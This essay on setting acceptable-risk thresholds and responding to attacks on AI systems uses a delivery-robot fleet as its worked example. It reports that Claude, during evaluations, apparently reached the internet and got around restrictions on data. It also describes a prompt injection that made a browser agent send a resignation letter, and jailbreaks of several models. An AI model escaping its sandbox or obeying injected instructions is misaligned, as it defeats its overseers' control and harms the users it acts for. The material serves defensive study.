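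The result depends heavily on which human record the firm chooses. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 40,901 road deaths in 2023, or 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles. Suppose the robots' trips average one mile and one serious injury in ten is fatal. Their limit then allows 1 death per 100 million miles, slightly better than American traffic. But most people killed on American roads are inside vehicles, and a delivery robot carries nobody. Only 7,314 of the deaths were pedestrians, about 0.23 per 100 million miles. The robots' limit is more than four times too high by that comparison, and a fair limit would probably be lower still, because cars travel much faster than delivery robots.

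Averages also don't show whether many failures will happen together, which matters under attack. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but all 1,000 robots run the same model, so a pattern that causes an error in one is likely to cause it in the rest on the same day.

### Fixed limits and "as low as reasonably practicable"

HSE considers a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year unacceptable for workers whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. The limit is stricter for the public, at 1 in 10,000 a year, where people are exposed to a danger because society as a whole benefits from it. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for either group and does not usually require further reductions. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

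A resident who meets the robots 1,000 times a year would face an annual risk of death of about 1 in a million from a model at its threshold, again assuming that one serious injury in ten is fatal. That risk is at the lower line. Someone wearing the pattern faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per encounter and would reach the upper limit for a whole year after ten encounters. This resident would have that many in less than four days.

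The main attraction of a limit per person is that it rules out intolerable risks to a few people even when the fleet average is low. HSE also expects good-practice precautions to be in place however short the exposure. A machine needs a guard even if somebody uses it for only a few minutes, and by the same reasoning the firm could not defend the danger to wearers by saying it will last only ten days.

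The limits are generous. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE based the 1 in 1,000 figure on the risk people already faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector, both far below the limit. HSE stresses that the numbers are guidelines, and in most cases it expects an operator to start with established good practice, whatever the risk estimate is.

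That works well for a chemical plant, where good practice has built up over decades. HSE recognises that good practice may not exist for hazards that are new or little studied, and a published attack on a neural network will often be both.

### A matrix of severity and probability

The US military standard assigns each hazard a severity category and a probability level, which together determine one of four risk levels. In the 2012 text, a catastrophic hazard can kill or cause a loss of at least $10 million. A critical hazard can cause permanent partial disability or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. The probabilities below are the standard's examples for the life of one item.

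| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

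The acceptance threshold then depends on rank, because a higher level of risk needs a more senior person to accept it. A risk matrix is quick to use and doesn't require precise data. Gill (2012) explains in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the standard, that teams may describe how often a hazard occurs in words when they have no figures.

The team assesses software separately. It rates how much control the software has, combines that rating with the severity of a possible accident into a criticality index, and uses the index to decide how rigorous the analysis and testing must be. AI has no equivalent index. A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, pointed out that the standard contained no guidance on machine learning and that a revision was under way.

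That revision, MIL-STD-882F, could supply such an index, but it does not seem to have appeared by mid-2026. DeLuca and Vega, two Pentagon officials, wrote in their progress report *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that the decision to revise it still needed approval. In June 2026 a standards catalogue still listed the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current edition. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), dated 1 May, refers to 882E too.

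Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, objected that matrices can put risks in the wrong order. The military matrix does so when judged by expected loss. It rates a 2 in a million chance of losing $10 million as Serious, because the hazard is catastrophic and remote, though the expected loss is $20. A 9 in 10,000 chance of losing $9 million is rated only Medium, because the hazard is critical and remote, though the expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much. In most lists of robot hazards, severe hazards would be rare and mild ones common, and Cox showed that the errors are worst under those conditions, where a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

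Because the bands are wide, an attack can also raise the risk without changing its rating. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 trips in its life. At the firm's threshold, its chance of killing somebody is 1 in 10,000, which the matrix classes as catastrophic and remote, and therefore Serious. If 8 in every 10,000 pedestrians start to wear the pattern, the chance rises ninefold, to 9 in 10,000, but the rating is still Serious.

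Defenders can argue that a matrix is meant to give extra weight to catastrophes, and that expected loss is not the only sensible way to rank risks. That explains some of the reordering, but hardly a factor of 400. A better defence is that the standard lets teams use a different matrix with formal approval, so the firm could split the remote band into three. It could also use the matrix only for a first sorting, then calculate the expected loss for anything that might kill someone. For an attack on a vision model, where the firm can estimate most of the factors, I would trust the calculation over the matrix rating.

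### Expected cost against benefit

The fourth method puts a price on the harm and is used to judge whether the next safeguard is worth its cost. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At HSE's 2003 values, which include £1,336,800 for a death, eliminating this risk is worth £9,283 over the life of the plant.

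The company must be prepared to spend more than the £9,283 benefit, because UK law requires a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE therefore multiplies the benefit by a factor that grows with the risk. It considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the most the company might reasonably spend is about £93,000.

On the same values, the robot fleet's expected 0.73 serious injuries a year cost about £234,000, if one in ten is fatal and the rest are permanently disabling. A better brake that halved the number of injuries would be worth £117 per robot per year. With a factor of 10, the firm would have to fit the brake if it cost up to £1,170 per robot per year.

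Cost-benefit analysis shows where spending the next pound would do the most good, but it sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person, so a large enough benefit could seem to justify almost anything. HSE therefore does not let a company use it to defend an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice. Fixed limits and cost-benefit analysis work better together than either does alone, because the limits protect individuals and the analysis guides decisions about risks below them.

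### Whether the numbers are guesses

All these methods need estimates, and critics can fairly say that many are guesses. If the true value of each of the four factors in the robot calculation is three times the estimate, the true risk is 81 times the stated risk. The firm would then cause a serious injury about every six days rather than every 500.

Probabilities are harder to estimate for software than for hardware. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that hardware can fail at random through wear, while software failures are systematic, so nobody can measure them as random events. A given image either fools a given model or does not, so the probability of a miss depends on the operational profile, which an attacker can change overnight. Even a long record of past attacks will not give a reliable probability that somebody will publish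 a working pattern next month.

The usual reply is that the decision is just as much a guess without the numbers. Writing out the calculation at least shows which guess matters and which ones the firm can check. The firm can count pedestrians per trip with a day's work, and it can measure the brake on a test track with the vision model switched off, using dummies that step out suddenly. The share of contacts that cause serious injury is harder to measure because contacts are rare. HSE expects companies to vary uncertain inputs and see whether the conclusion changes, and notes that some inputs may be out by a factor of three or more.

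A stated figure can also be publicly shown to be wrong. If the firm's claim of one serious injury in 500 days were correct, three would happen within 30 days in fewer than one in 20,000 such periods. If the firm had promised only that its robots were "safe", nobody could test the claim this way.

The firm does better to assume that the attack pattern is in use and state the risk to a wearer, as with the second threshold above, than to guess at the attacker's plans. Whether tests can show that the model meets such a threshold is a separate statistical question.

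### Matching the tests to the risk

The US military formally requires programmes to link testing to risk. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines a risk-based level of testing as an assessment of how much independent testing a programme needs for a defensible scope, given the upcoming decision and the data already available. Teams update this assessment throughout the system's life and combine it with a mission-based risk assessment, which examines realistic missions and what an adversary could do to them.

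The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies this to AI. Both assessments must inform the test strategy. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and live-fire testing, which covers a system's ability to survive attack, must include poisoning and evasion attacks. The strategy must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or surroundings that may call for more tests, and a new attack would be such a change.

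The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It would normally cover a pedestrian detector like the robots', but not a chatbot. The manual states this limit openly, but the limit excludes many of the systems that people most want to use.

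In *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) offer a way to choose tests. They sort risks along four dimensions: the phase of the AI lifecycle, the problem the system solves, the type of learning algorithm, and the system's interactions with people, other equipment and its surroundings. They then match test methods and measures to each risk. Their examples include poisoned data at the start of a project and hostile model updates after release.

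They also arrange testing in layers. The bottom layer consists of ordinary hardware and software tests for the application, followed by tests of the learned component, then of the whole system with its users. The top layer is the test schedule, which should follow the pace of change, because faults go undetected when updates come faster than tests. A system that never changes may need one round of tests, while one retrained nightly needs tests every night.

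The robot firm has this problem because it can retrain its model in 6 hours but needs 240 hours to test it, long enough to produce 40 new versions. TRAITES gives the firm a reason to prepare a shorter test programme before an attack, while there is time to decide which tests must stay. TRAITES does not specify what level of risk to accept, so the firm would still need one of the four methods above.

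### Thresholds for general-purpose models

A delivery robot has one job, and its designers can trace how a miss leads to an injury. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has millions of users and no fixed list of tasks. Its developer can set a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly chance that the model contributes to a disaster of a stated size. Or the developer can set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop, such as being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

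In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds address what people care about, but estimates of the risk are too unreliable to be the basis for most decisions. Capabilities are easier to test, though a capability is only one cause of harm. The robot firm did much the same when it turned a limit on injuries into a limit on misses. But the steps between capability and harm are harder to quantify for frontier AI. The firm can measure its brake, whereas nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt a biological attack or how far a model's help would raise their chances.

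The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly requires companies that sign it to define tiers of systemic risk by a model's capabilities. They may also add estimates of the risk itself. The companies' own frameworks rely on capabilities too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which run from 1 to 5. The company's models were then at level 2, and Anthropic applied the level 3 protections to a model a few months later, in May 2025.

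A capability threshold alone is a poor way to detect the added risk from an attack. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, raises the risk without making the model more capable. Developers therefore also need a threshold for the safeguards, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that get through, and need to check whether the safeguards still meet it after each new jailbreak.

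### Who sets the limit

The developer usually profits from release and also decides how much risk is acceptable. Critics see a conflict of interest, and evidence from general-purpose AI supports them. Cars and aircraft have standards that tie the rigour of the safety work to the level of risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that no such standard exists for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

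Google DeepMind argued in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, that its model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company provided no analysis of whether the rigour of its work matched the seriousness of the hazard. The outside reviewers made their own estimate and concluded that the case probably called for a high level of rigour, because the possible harm was severe and exposure would be wide if Google used the model across products such as Search, Android and Chrome.

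Supporters of stated risk can answer that the developer does not have to choose the level. The UK's risk limits grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inquiry's 1986 report said that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk, and recommended publishing guidelines that the public, experts and Parliament could debate.

Public demand can also lead a government to regulate an activity even when the measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the UK consulted on licensing companies that run adventure activities. The historic risk of death was low, and the government normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and asbestos. People wanted licensing anyway, and the rules came into force in 1996.

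These replies are convincing where a regulator exists and has time to consult. The robot firm's limit of 1 serious injury in 10 million trips has no such backing unless someone outside the firm has agreed to it. The firm should get that agreement before an attack, because once it is losing money on parked robots, it has a financial incentive to judge a higher risk acceptable.

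## The case for releasing a fix at once and watching it in use

The robot firm has a retrained model after 6 hours, but its full tests take another 10 days. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 wears the pattern, the old model misses 20 wearers a day across the fleet, or about 205 by the time the tests end. Supporters of a quick release would deploy the new model on the first day and treat its early use as part of the testing.

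Supporters of releasing a fix at once argue first that updates must keep pace with attackers. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that US military systems now need updates within hours, days or weeks, because opponents change tactics that quickly. In 2024, the US Navy updated the Aegis combat software on its warships at sea. No test fully anticipates a determined opponent, so engineers have to build systems that they can change fast. Schmidt and colleagues do not want less testing, though. They warn that the Pentagon can already field software faster than anyone can assess it, and that one bad update could cause failures across many connected systems.

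Real use also supplies evidence much faster than simulation. The fleet meets 200,000 pedestrians a day, so it passes the 240,000 encounters of the full test programme in 29 hours. These encounters happen on real streets, where some people wear fancy dress or have the low sun behind them. However, nobody labels the results. In a simulation, the testers know where every pedestrian stands, but a robot on the street has no record of a person its model failed to detect unless another sensor picks that person up.

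The remaining argument is that a firm needs less proof for a change it can quickly undo. Suppose the new model misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, ten times the limit. On the whole fleet for ten days, it would cause 1,800 more misses than a model at the limit, but on 20 robots for one day it would cause fewer than 4 more. The argument holds only for harm that somebody notices soon. Rolling back a model cannot undo an injury or retract dangerous instructions that a chatbot has already given.

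### From the first report to the last robot

A rapid response has eight steps, and each can miss something.

1. Detect the attack. The robots can log every time the laser brake stops them for an obstacle that the vision model did not report, and engineers can look for clusters. Outsiders also send in reports. Attacks that leave no trace in the logs get past this step, and so do reports that nobody reads. In December 2026, for example, a researcher complained that a bypass of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company was not answering him, as iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported.
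2. Reproduce it. An engineer prints the pattern, puts it on a dummy and sends a robot past. Without a failure they can repeat, the engineers cannot tell whether a repair works. They may reproduce only one form of the attack, such as a shirt in daylight, while people on the street also carry the pattern on umbrellas.
3. Generate variants. Software changes the colours, size, folds and lighting to turn one pattern into thousands of training examples. All of them resemble the original, so a pattern that works on another principle will not be among them.
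4. Retrain the model or add a filter. A filter is usually quicker, but it may make the robots stop for every striped jumper. Retraining may cause regressions anywhere.
5. Run a short fixed test set. The firm uses the same cases before every emergency release, so that it can compare the results. Two hours of simulation give 2,000 encounters. A model that misses 1 pedestrian in 100 would miss about 20 of them and clearly fail. One that misses 1 in 1,000 has about 1 chance in 7 of getting through without a single miss.
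6. Release the update to a small share. The firm might pick 20 robots at random from the whole city. If it picks the 20 nearest the workshop, it learns about the streets near the workshop. An attacker can also wait until every robot has the update before trying anything new.
7. Compare error rates with the old version. Both versions should run on the same days and in similar streets, or a wet week may look like a bad model. The firm can count brake interventions and needless stops. An average can still hide a large rise in misses for a small group, such as wheelchair users.
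8. Widen the release or roll back. The firm should write the rule before it sees the results. It might roll back if the 20 robots miss three pedestrians in a day. A model exactly at the limit would set off that rule on fewer than 1 day in 100, and a model ten times worse would do so on about 3 days in 4. Rolling back restores the known weakness, so the firm also needs a fallback mode.

Somebody also has to decide which reports justify an immediate release. In a draft severity scale from 2026, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which the company may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to the attacker's existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. By the same reasoning, the robot firm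 could give a downloadable pattern much higher priority than one that takes a laboratory a month to make.

### How much 20 robots can show

Twenty robots meet 4,000 pedestrians a day. A model at the limit would miss one every two and a half days, and a model twice as bad would miss one every 30 hours. The firm would need about three weeks to have an 80% chance of catching the worse model, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 200 robots, it would need a little over two days. The firm can therefore use a small release to detect a disastrous update quickly, but would need much longer to detect a modest decline.

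The firm learns even less about the attack itself from watching the fix in use. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 wears the pattern, the 20 robots meet a wearer only once every two and a half days. The firm has to use its test track to learn whether the fix stops the pattern, because engineers there can walk past in the shirt as often as they like.

Staging also leaves most of the fleet exposed for longer. Suppose the firm finishes its short tests at hour 8, runs the new model on 20 robots for a day and on 200 for just over two days, and then updates the rest. If the new model detects every wearer, the fleet misses about 62 wearers in all. Updating every robot at hour 6 would cut that to 5.

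The case for staging depends on how long people take to notice a fault. A tenfold rise in misses would show up on the full fleet within a few hours. A firm that automatically counts misses and rolls back updates could then withdraw the model before it did much more damage than it would have done on 20 robots. If the only sign is complaints that arrive the next day, the fleet will have missed an extra 180 people by then. Staging helps most with faults that no instrument counts and faults that could stop all 1,000 robots at once.

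### A malware filter repaired in three days

The Cylance case from 2019 is an early example of a quick fix to a commercial machine-learning product. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify files as harmless or malicious. On 18 July, two researchers from Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, published a simple way to disguise malware to get it past the network, without having warned the company. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the work took about a week and that the bypass succeeded on close to 90% of 384 malicious files. Cylance's internal tests found a 50% success rate.

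Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) announced that it had repaired the version on its own servers and would send the update to customers' computers over the next few days. Engineers had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features of a file carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. These changes went further than a list of forbidden files. One of the researchers, Adi Ashkenazy, had told SearchSecurity that the company could produce such a list quickly but attackers would easily defeat it. He had said a proper repair would need retraining and rigorous validation.

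Outside validation came on 6 September, when BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported the results of a test it had requested from SE Labs, a testing company. SE Labs had disguised common malware with the original technique and several others, and the report said the updated product caught every variation. A customer who had waited for that result before installing the update would have spent seven weeks with a filter that unskilled attackers could bypass.

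The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that tracks software vulnerabilities, was less optimistic in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It expected the patch to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgement on attacks against similar networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and presented no new bypass. SE Labs tried only techniques that it knew or could reasonably expect, so its result does not contradict that judgement. Neither of BlackBerry's posts gives the number of harmless files that the new version blocked by mistake, and such mistakes are the most likely harm from a hurried change to a filter.

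### From one example to a filter

Cylance's engineers worked out their repair by hand. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers could automate much of this work for language models, using six families of jailbreak, including requests written in code and requests spread over a long conversation. For each family, the researchers gave the defence one successful attack. A language model then made 1,000 attempts to imitate it, each aimed at a different harmful request. The researchers used the imitations and harmless questions from real users to retrain a small model that screens inputs before they reach the chatbot.

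On fresh attacks from the same families, the success rate fell by 99.6%, averaged over three chatbots. On altered versions of the attacks, such as the same trick with a different code, it fell by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless questions barely rose. The altered versions were new to the filter, but they all belonged to the six families it had already seen, so the experiment does not show how the filter would handle an attack from a new family.

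Most of the improvement came from the imitations. With one example per family and no imitations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, fresh and altered ones combined. With the full set, about 1.3% did. Peng and colleagues also had a model write text-matching rules, which are closer to the block list that Ashkenazy dismissed. The rules worked well on attacks like the examples but noticeably worse on the altered ones.

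The method assumes that the company can recognise a harmful answer after the chatbot has sent it. Peng and colleagues expect the method to work best when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs many exchanges, and warn that it may be inadequate where one answer can cause great harm. It is therefore a poor fit for a chatbot that can help with biological weapons. It suits the robots fairly well while their laser brakes work, because a wearer they miss then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury.

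### Finding the attack before outsiders do

Companies now run similar cycles on their products. ChatGPT Atlas is an OpenAI web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Its main weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Fortune (2025) reported that users demonstrated such attacks soon after the launch in October 2025, and that OpenAI responded that it had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns.

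Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company looks for new attacks itself. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections, rewarding it for the ones that worked. The model can try each draft on a simulated copy of the browser agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the draft. Outsiders don't see that reasoning, which gives the company an advantage. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

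OpenAI then trained the browser agent against the attacks it had found, sent the new model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. It can feed attacks seen in the wild into the same cycle. Finding attacks before attackers do is probably the best way to shorten an exposure window, since the repair may be ready before the window opens. But OpenAI does not report attack success rates from before or after the update, the time from discovery to repair, or whether it released the model in stages. Its account is good evidence that a large company can work this way, but without these details it is hard to tell how much safer users became.

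In 2026, Anthropic reported how often a fix blocked an attack, though it made the fix while the model was offline. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, after a US government order, and restored it on 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

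That kind of drawback can last for weeks. Fable 5 has a separate filter for biology, which sends questions it flags as risky to a less capable model. On 7 August, more than five weeks after the model's return, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Many of the diverted questions had been everyday ones about health, such as what a laboratory result means. A firm that adds a broad filter in an emergency should set a date for narrowing it.

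A company can also release a quick fix before outside testers have verified it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI reports that it then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration error in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from verifying the final safeguards. Other testers' most serious jailbreaks no longer worked at launch. Still, the most useful check on a fix is a second attempt by the people who broke the system, and a company in a hurry should make it one of the last checks it gives up.

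### Whether a fix stops the next attack

Critics object that this prepares a company only for the attack it has just seen. The 99% figure for Fable 5 concerns one technique. Researchers found in 2025 that attackers who adapt to a defence could defeat most of the published defences tested. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. OpenAI does not expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts see the risk as built into AI browsers.

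Supporters of rapid response can accept all of that, because they need only show that each round makes the next attack harder. The main evidence comes from AISI, which found that experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks the models, credits the companies' engineering work, since more capable models are not reliably harder to break. The protection is uneven, because his team needed about 5 hours to unlock biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

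These figures show that sustained work on safeguards can slow attackers down. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from repeated fixes, because the companies also redesigned their safeguards between models. Fixes were at least part of the work. AISI tells the companies what it finds, and "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies says in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Star. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards alone uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

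How long a system is exposed depends on both the attackers' speed and the company's. Suppose attackers need S days to find a new bypass, publish it at once, and start looking for another when the company releases its fix F days later. The system is then exposed for a share F/(F + S) of the time. With Cylance's figures, a week to find the bypass and three days to fix it, that share is 30%. If the robot firm faced the same attackers and took 10 days and 6 hours to make each repair, it would be exposed 59% of the time. If the fix took three days but attackers needed 40 times as long to find a bypass, exposure would fall to about 1%.

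The time needed to find a jailbreak can also fall. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, recounts that in January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak of its latest defences after more than 1,700 hours of attempts. In February AISI developed a stronger method of attack. By April AISI had broken GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it later needed only hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 and days to extend it to longer tasks. These were different systems, so the figures do not measure how far any one defence weakened. If finding each jailbreak takes six hours and fixing it takes three days, the system is exposed 92% of the time. Even if each fix takes only six hours, the system is exposed half the time.

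The calculation is too optimistic for the defender in one respect, because it leaves out patient attackers who find several bypasses in advance and publish the next as soon as the company repairs the last. Once a bypass is public, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, as with the shirt pattern. For the robots, a same-day fix is worth having if each new pattern takes weeks to design. If new patterns appear every few hours, the company would do better to rely on the laser brake than to keep retraining the vision model.

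## The case for restricting or switching off the system until the fix is tested

A firm that relies on its laser brake already depends less on the attacked model to protect people. Supporters of restriction would end that dependence completely by removing the attacked function once the firm confirms the attack. They would restore the service only after testing the fix, however long the tests take.

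If the robot firm halts its fleet an hour after people start wearing the pattern, the robots will have missed about one wearer, compared with 5 if it releases a working fix at hour 6 and 205 if it waits for the full tests. Halting also doesn't put a new model on the street, so pedestrians don't face regressions that a two-hour test missed.

The firm can rehearse a restriction before any attack by slowing the robots or sending them back to the depot on an ordinary Sunday. It then already has evidence about the restricted system when an attack comes. Halting the robots also protects them from new attack patterns as well as the current one, whereas the firm can't test a repair against an attack that nobody has thought of yet. The National Academies found that defences designed for known attacks "are not effective for novel attacks".

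Halting everything is the bluntest restriction, and a milder one may be enough.

### Cutting access and narrowing use

The mildest restriction blocks the attacker without changing the service for anyone else. The National Academies consider the first line of defence to be limiting an adversary's access to the AI component, through measures such as authentication, network protections and limits on the rate of requests. If an attacker needs 1,000 queries to find a working input, a cap of 50 a day per account stretches the work to 20 days, but an attacker with 20 accounts can still finish in one day.

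Access controls work best against an intruder on the firm's servers or someone still developing an attack, but they don't stop an attacker from using a pattern that anyone can download and print.

The next step is to keep the system running, but in fewer conditions. The robot firm could move its fleet to an industrial estate where a robot meets 1 pedestrian per trip instead of 10. If the same share of people there wore the pattern, the robots would miss 2 wearers a day instead of 20.

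Anthropic used restrictions of this kind in 2026 when its own models behaved in unintended ways during tests, with no attacker involved. On 23 July it began reviewing records of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which it asks a model to attack a test system that should have no internet connection. It found signs that Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the exposure had already lasted about three months before the evaluations stopped.

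A wider review found less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

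The evaluations could continue offline, but the company could no longer grade Claude on real-world tasks with internet access, as it had deliberately done in some tests. A restriction can therefore reduce the evidence that developers need for validation. The robot firm would likewise learn little about busy streets by operating only on an industrial estate.

### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs a machine, and a simpler one takes over when necessary. A monitor measures the machine's state many times a second, and a switching rule determines when to hand control to the simpler controller. That controller keeps the machine out of danger and is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The National Academies describe monitors of this sort, which compare an AI system's output with preset limits and take control if it falls outside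 them.

The switch has to happen while the safe controller can still succeed. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, and its brakes respond 0.3 seconds after a change in the scene, then slow it by 2 metres a second every second. The firm assumes that nobody approaches faster than 3 metres a second.

- Before the brakes respond, the robot travels 0.3 metres.
- It then takes half a second to stop and travels another 0.25 metres.
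- In those 0.8 seconds, the other person can cover 2.4 metres.

The total is 2.95 metres, which justifies requiring the robot to slow to a crawl whenever the laser detects anything within 3 metres. At half the speed, the total is 1.86 metres.

If the laser and brakes work as assumed, the robot will slow to a very low speed before anyone reaches it, even if an attacker has poisoned the vision model or wears a shirt designed to fool it. The firm can check this with calculations and tests on a track.

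The robots' existing laser brake is a basic form of runtime assurance, but it acts only at the last moment. In normal service the robots routinely pass within 3 metres of people and objects, because the vision model, unlike the laser, can tell a lamp post from a child. Under the 3-metre rule, a robot on an ordinary street would slow to 0.2 metres a second for most of the way. At that speed, a one-mile trip takes about 2 hours 15 minutes instead of 27 minutes, and the fleet would make about a fifth of its usual deliveries.

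The firm also needs a rule for handing control back to the vision model. If the model regained control the moment an object was 3.01 metres away, a robot could switch back and forth several times a second, so the rule might require the area to stay clear for two seconds first. During an attack, engineers would lock the robots in the fallback mode until the new model passed its tests.

A chatbot has no equally simple safe controller, because nobody can write a short program that answers questions safely. Its operator can make it refuse, pass the conversation to a person or switch to a less capable model, as Anthropic did with risky biology questions. For agents, the simplest fallback is to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks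 the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### A model kept in reserve

A firm that cannot operate on only a fifth of its deliveries might prepare a second full model. The National Academies suggest in one sentence that the US Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, but they do not explain how to build or test them. The name resembles the term for radar and radio settings that militaries keep secret until a war so that opponents cannot prepare for them.

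The firm would train two vision models for the robots before the service began, ideally on different data and with different designs. It would put both through the ten-day programme, use one on the street and keep the other where no outsider could query it or copy its weights. After an attack, it could switch within minutes to a model that had already passed every ordinary test, which neither a quick fix nor slowing the robots to a crawl would allow.

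The main doubt is whether the attack also works on the reserve model. Keeping a model secret stops people from designing attacks against it directly, but attacks often transfer between models, and two models trained on the same poisoned data could both have learned the same trigger. The firm can test the reserve model against a known pattern in an afternoon on the test track. If the reserve model misses 3 wearers in 10, switching to it would still reduce the misses from 20 a day to 6, which may be enough if the firm also lowers the speed.

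A reserve model stays secret only until the firm uses it. Attackers can then study it as they studied the first, so it gives the firm time to finish a repair but then needs replacing. The firm would also have to keep retesting the reserve as streets and fashions change, while earning nothing from it.

Reserve models probably make the most sense for users who cannot get a repair quickly. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that many military units near the front will lack the fast data links needed to retrain and retest models centrally. Those units could carry a tested reserve model.

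### Going back to the earlier version

Most operators already have another tested version, the one they used before. The largest recent example of operators returning to an earlier version was in aviation and involved neither AI nor an attacker.

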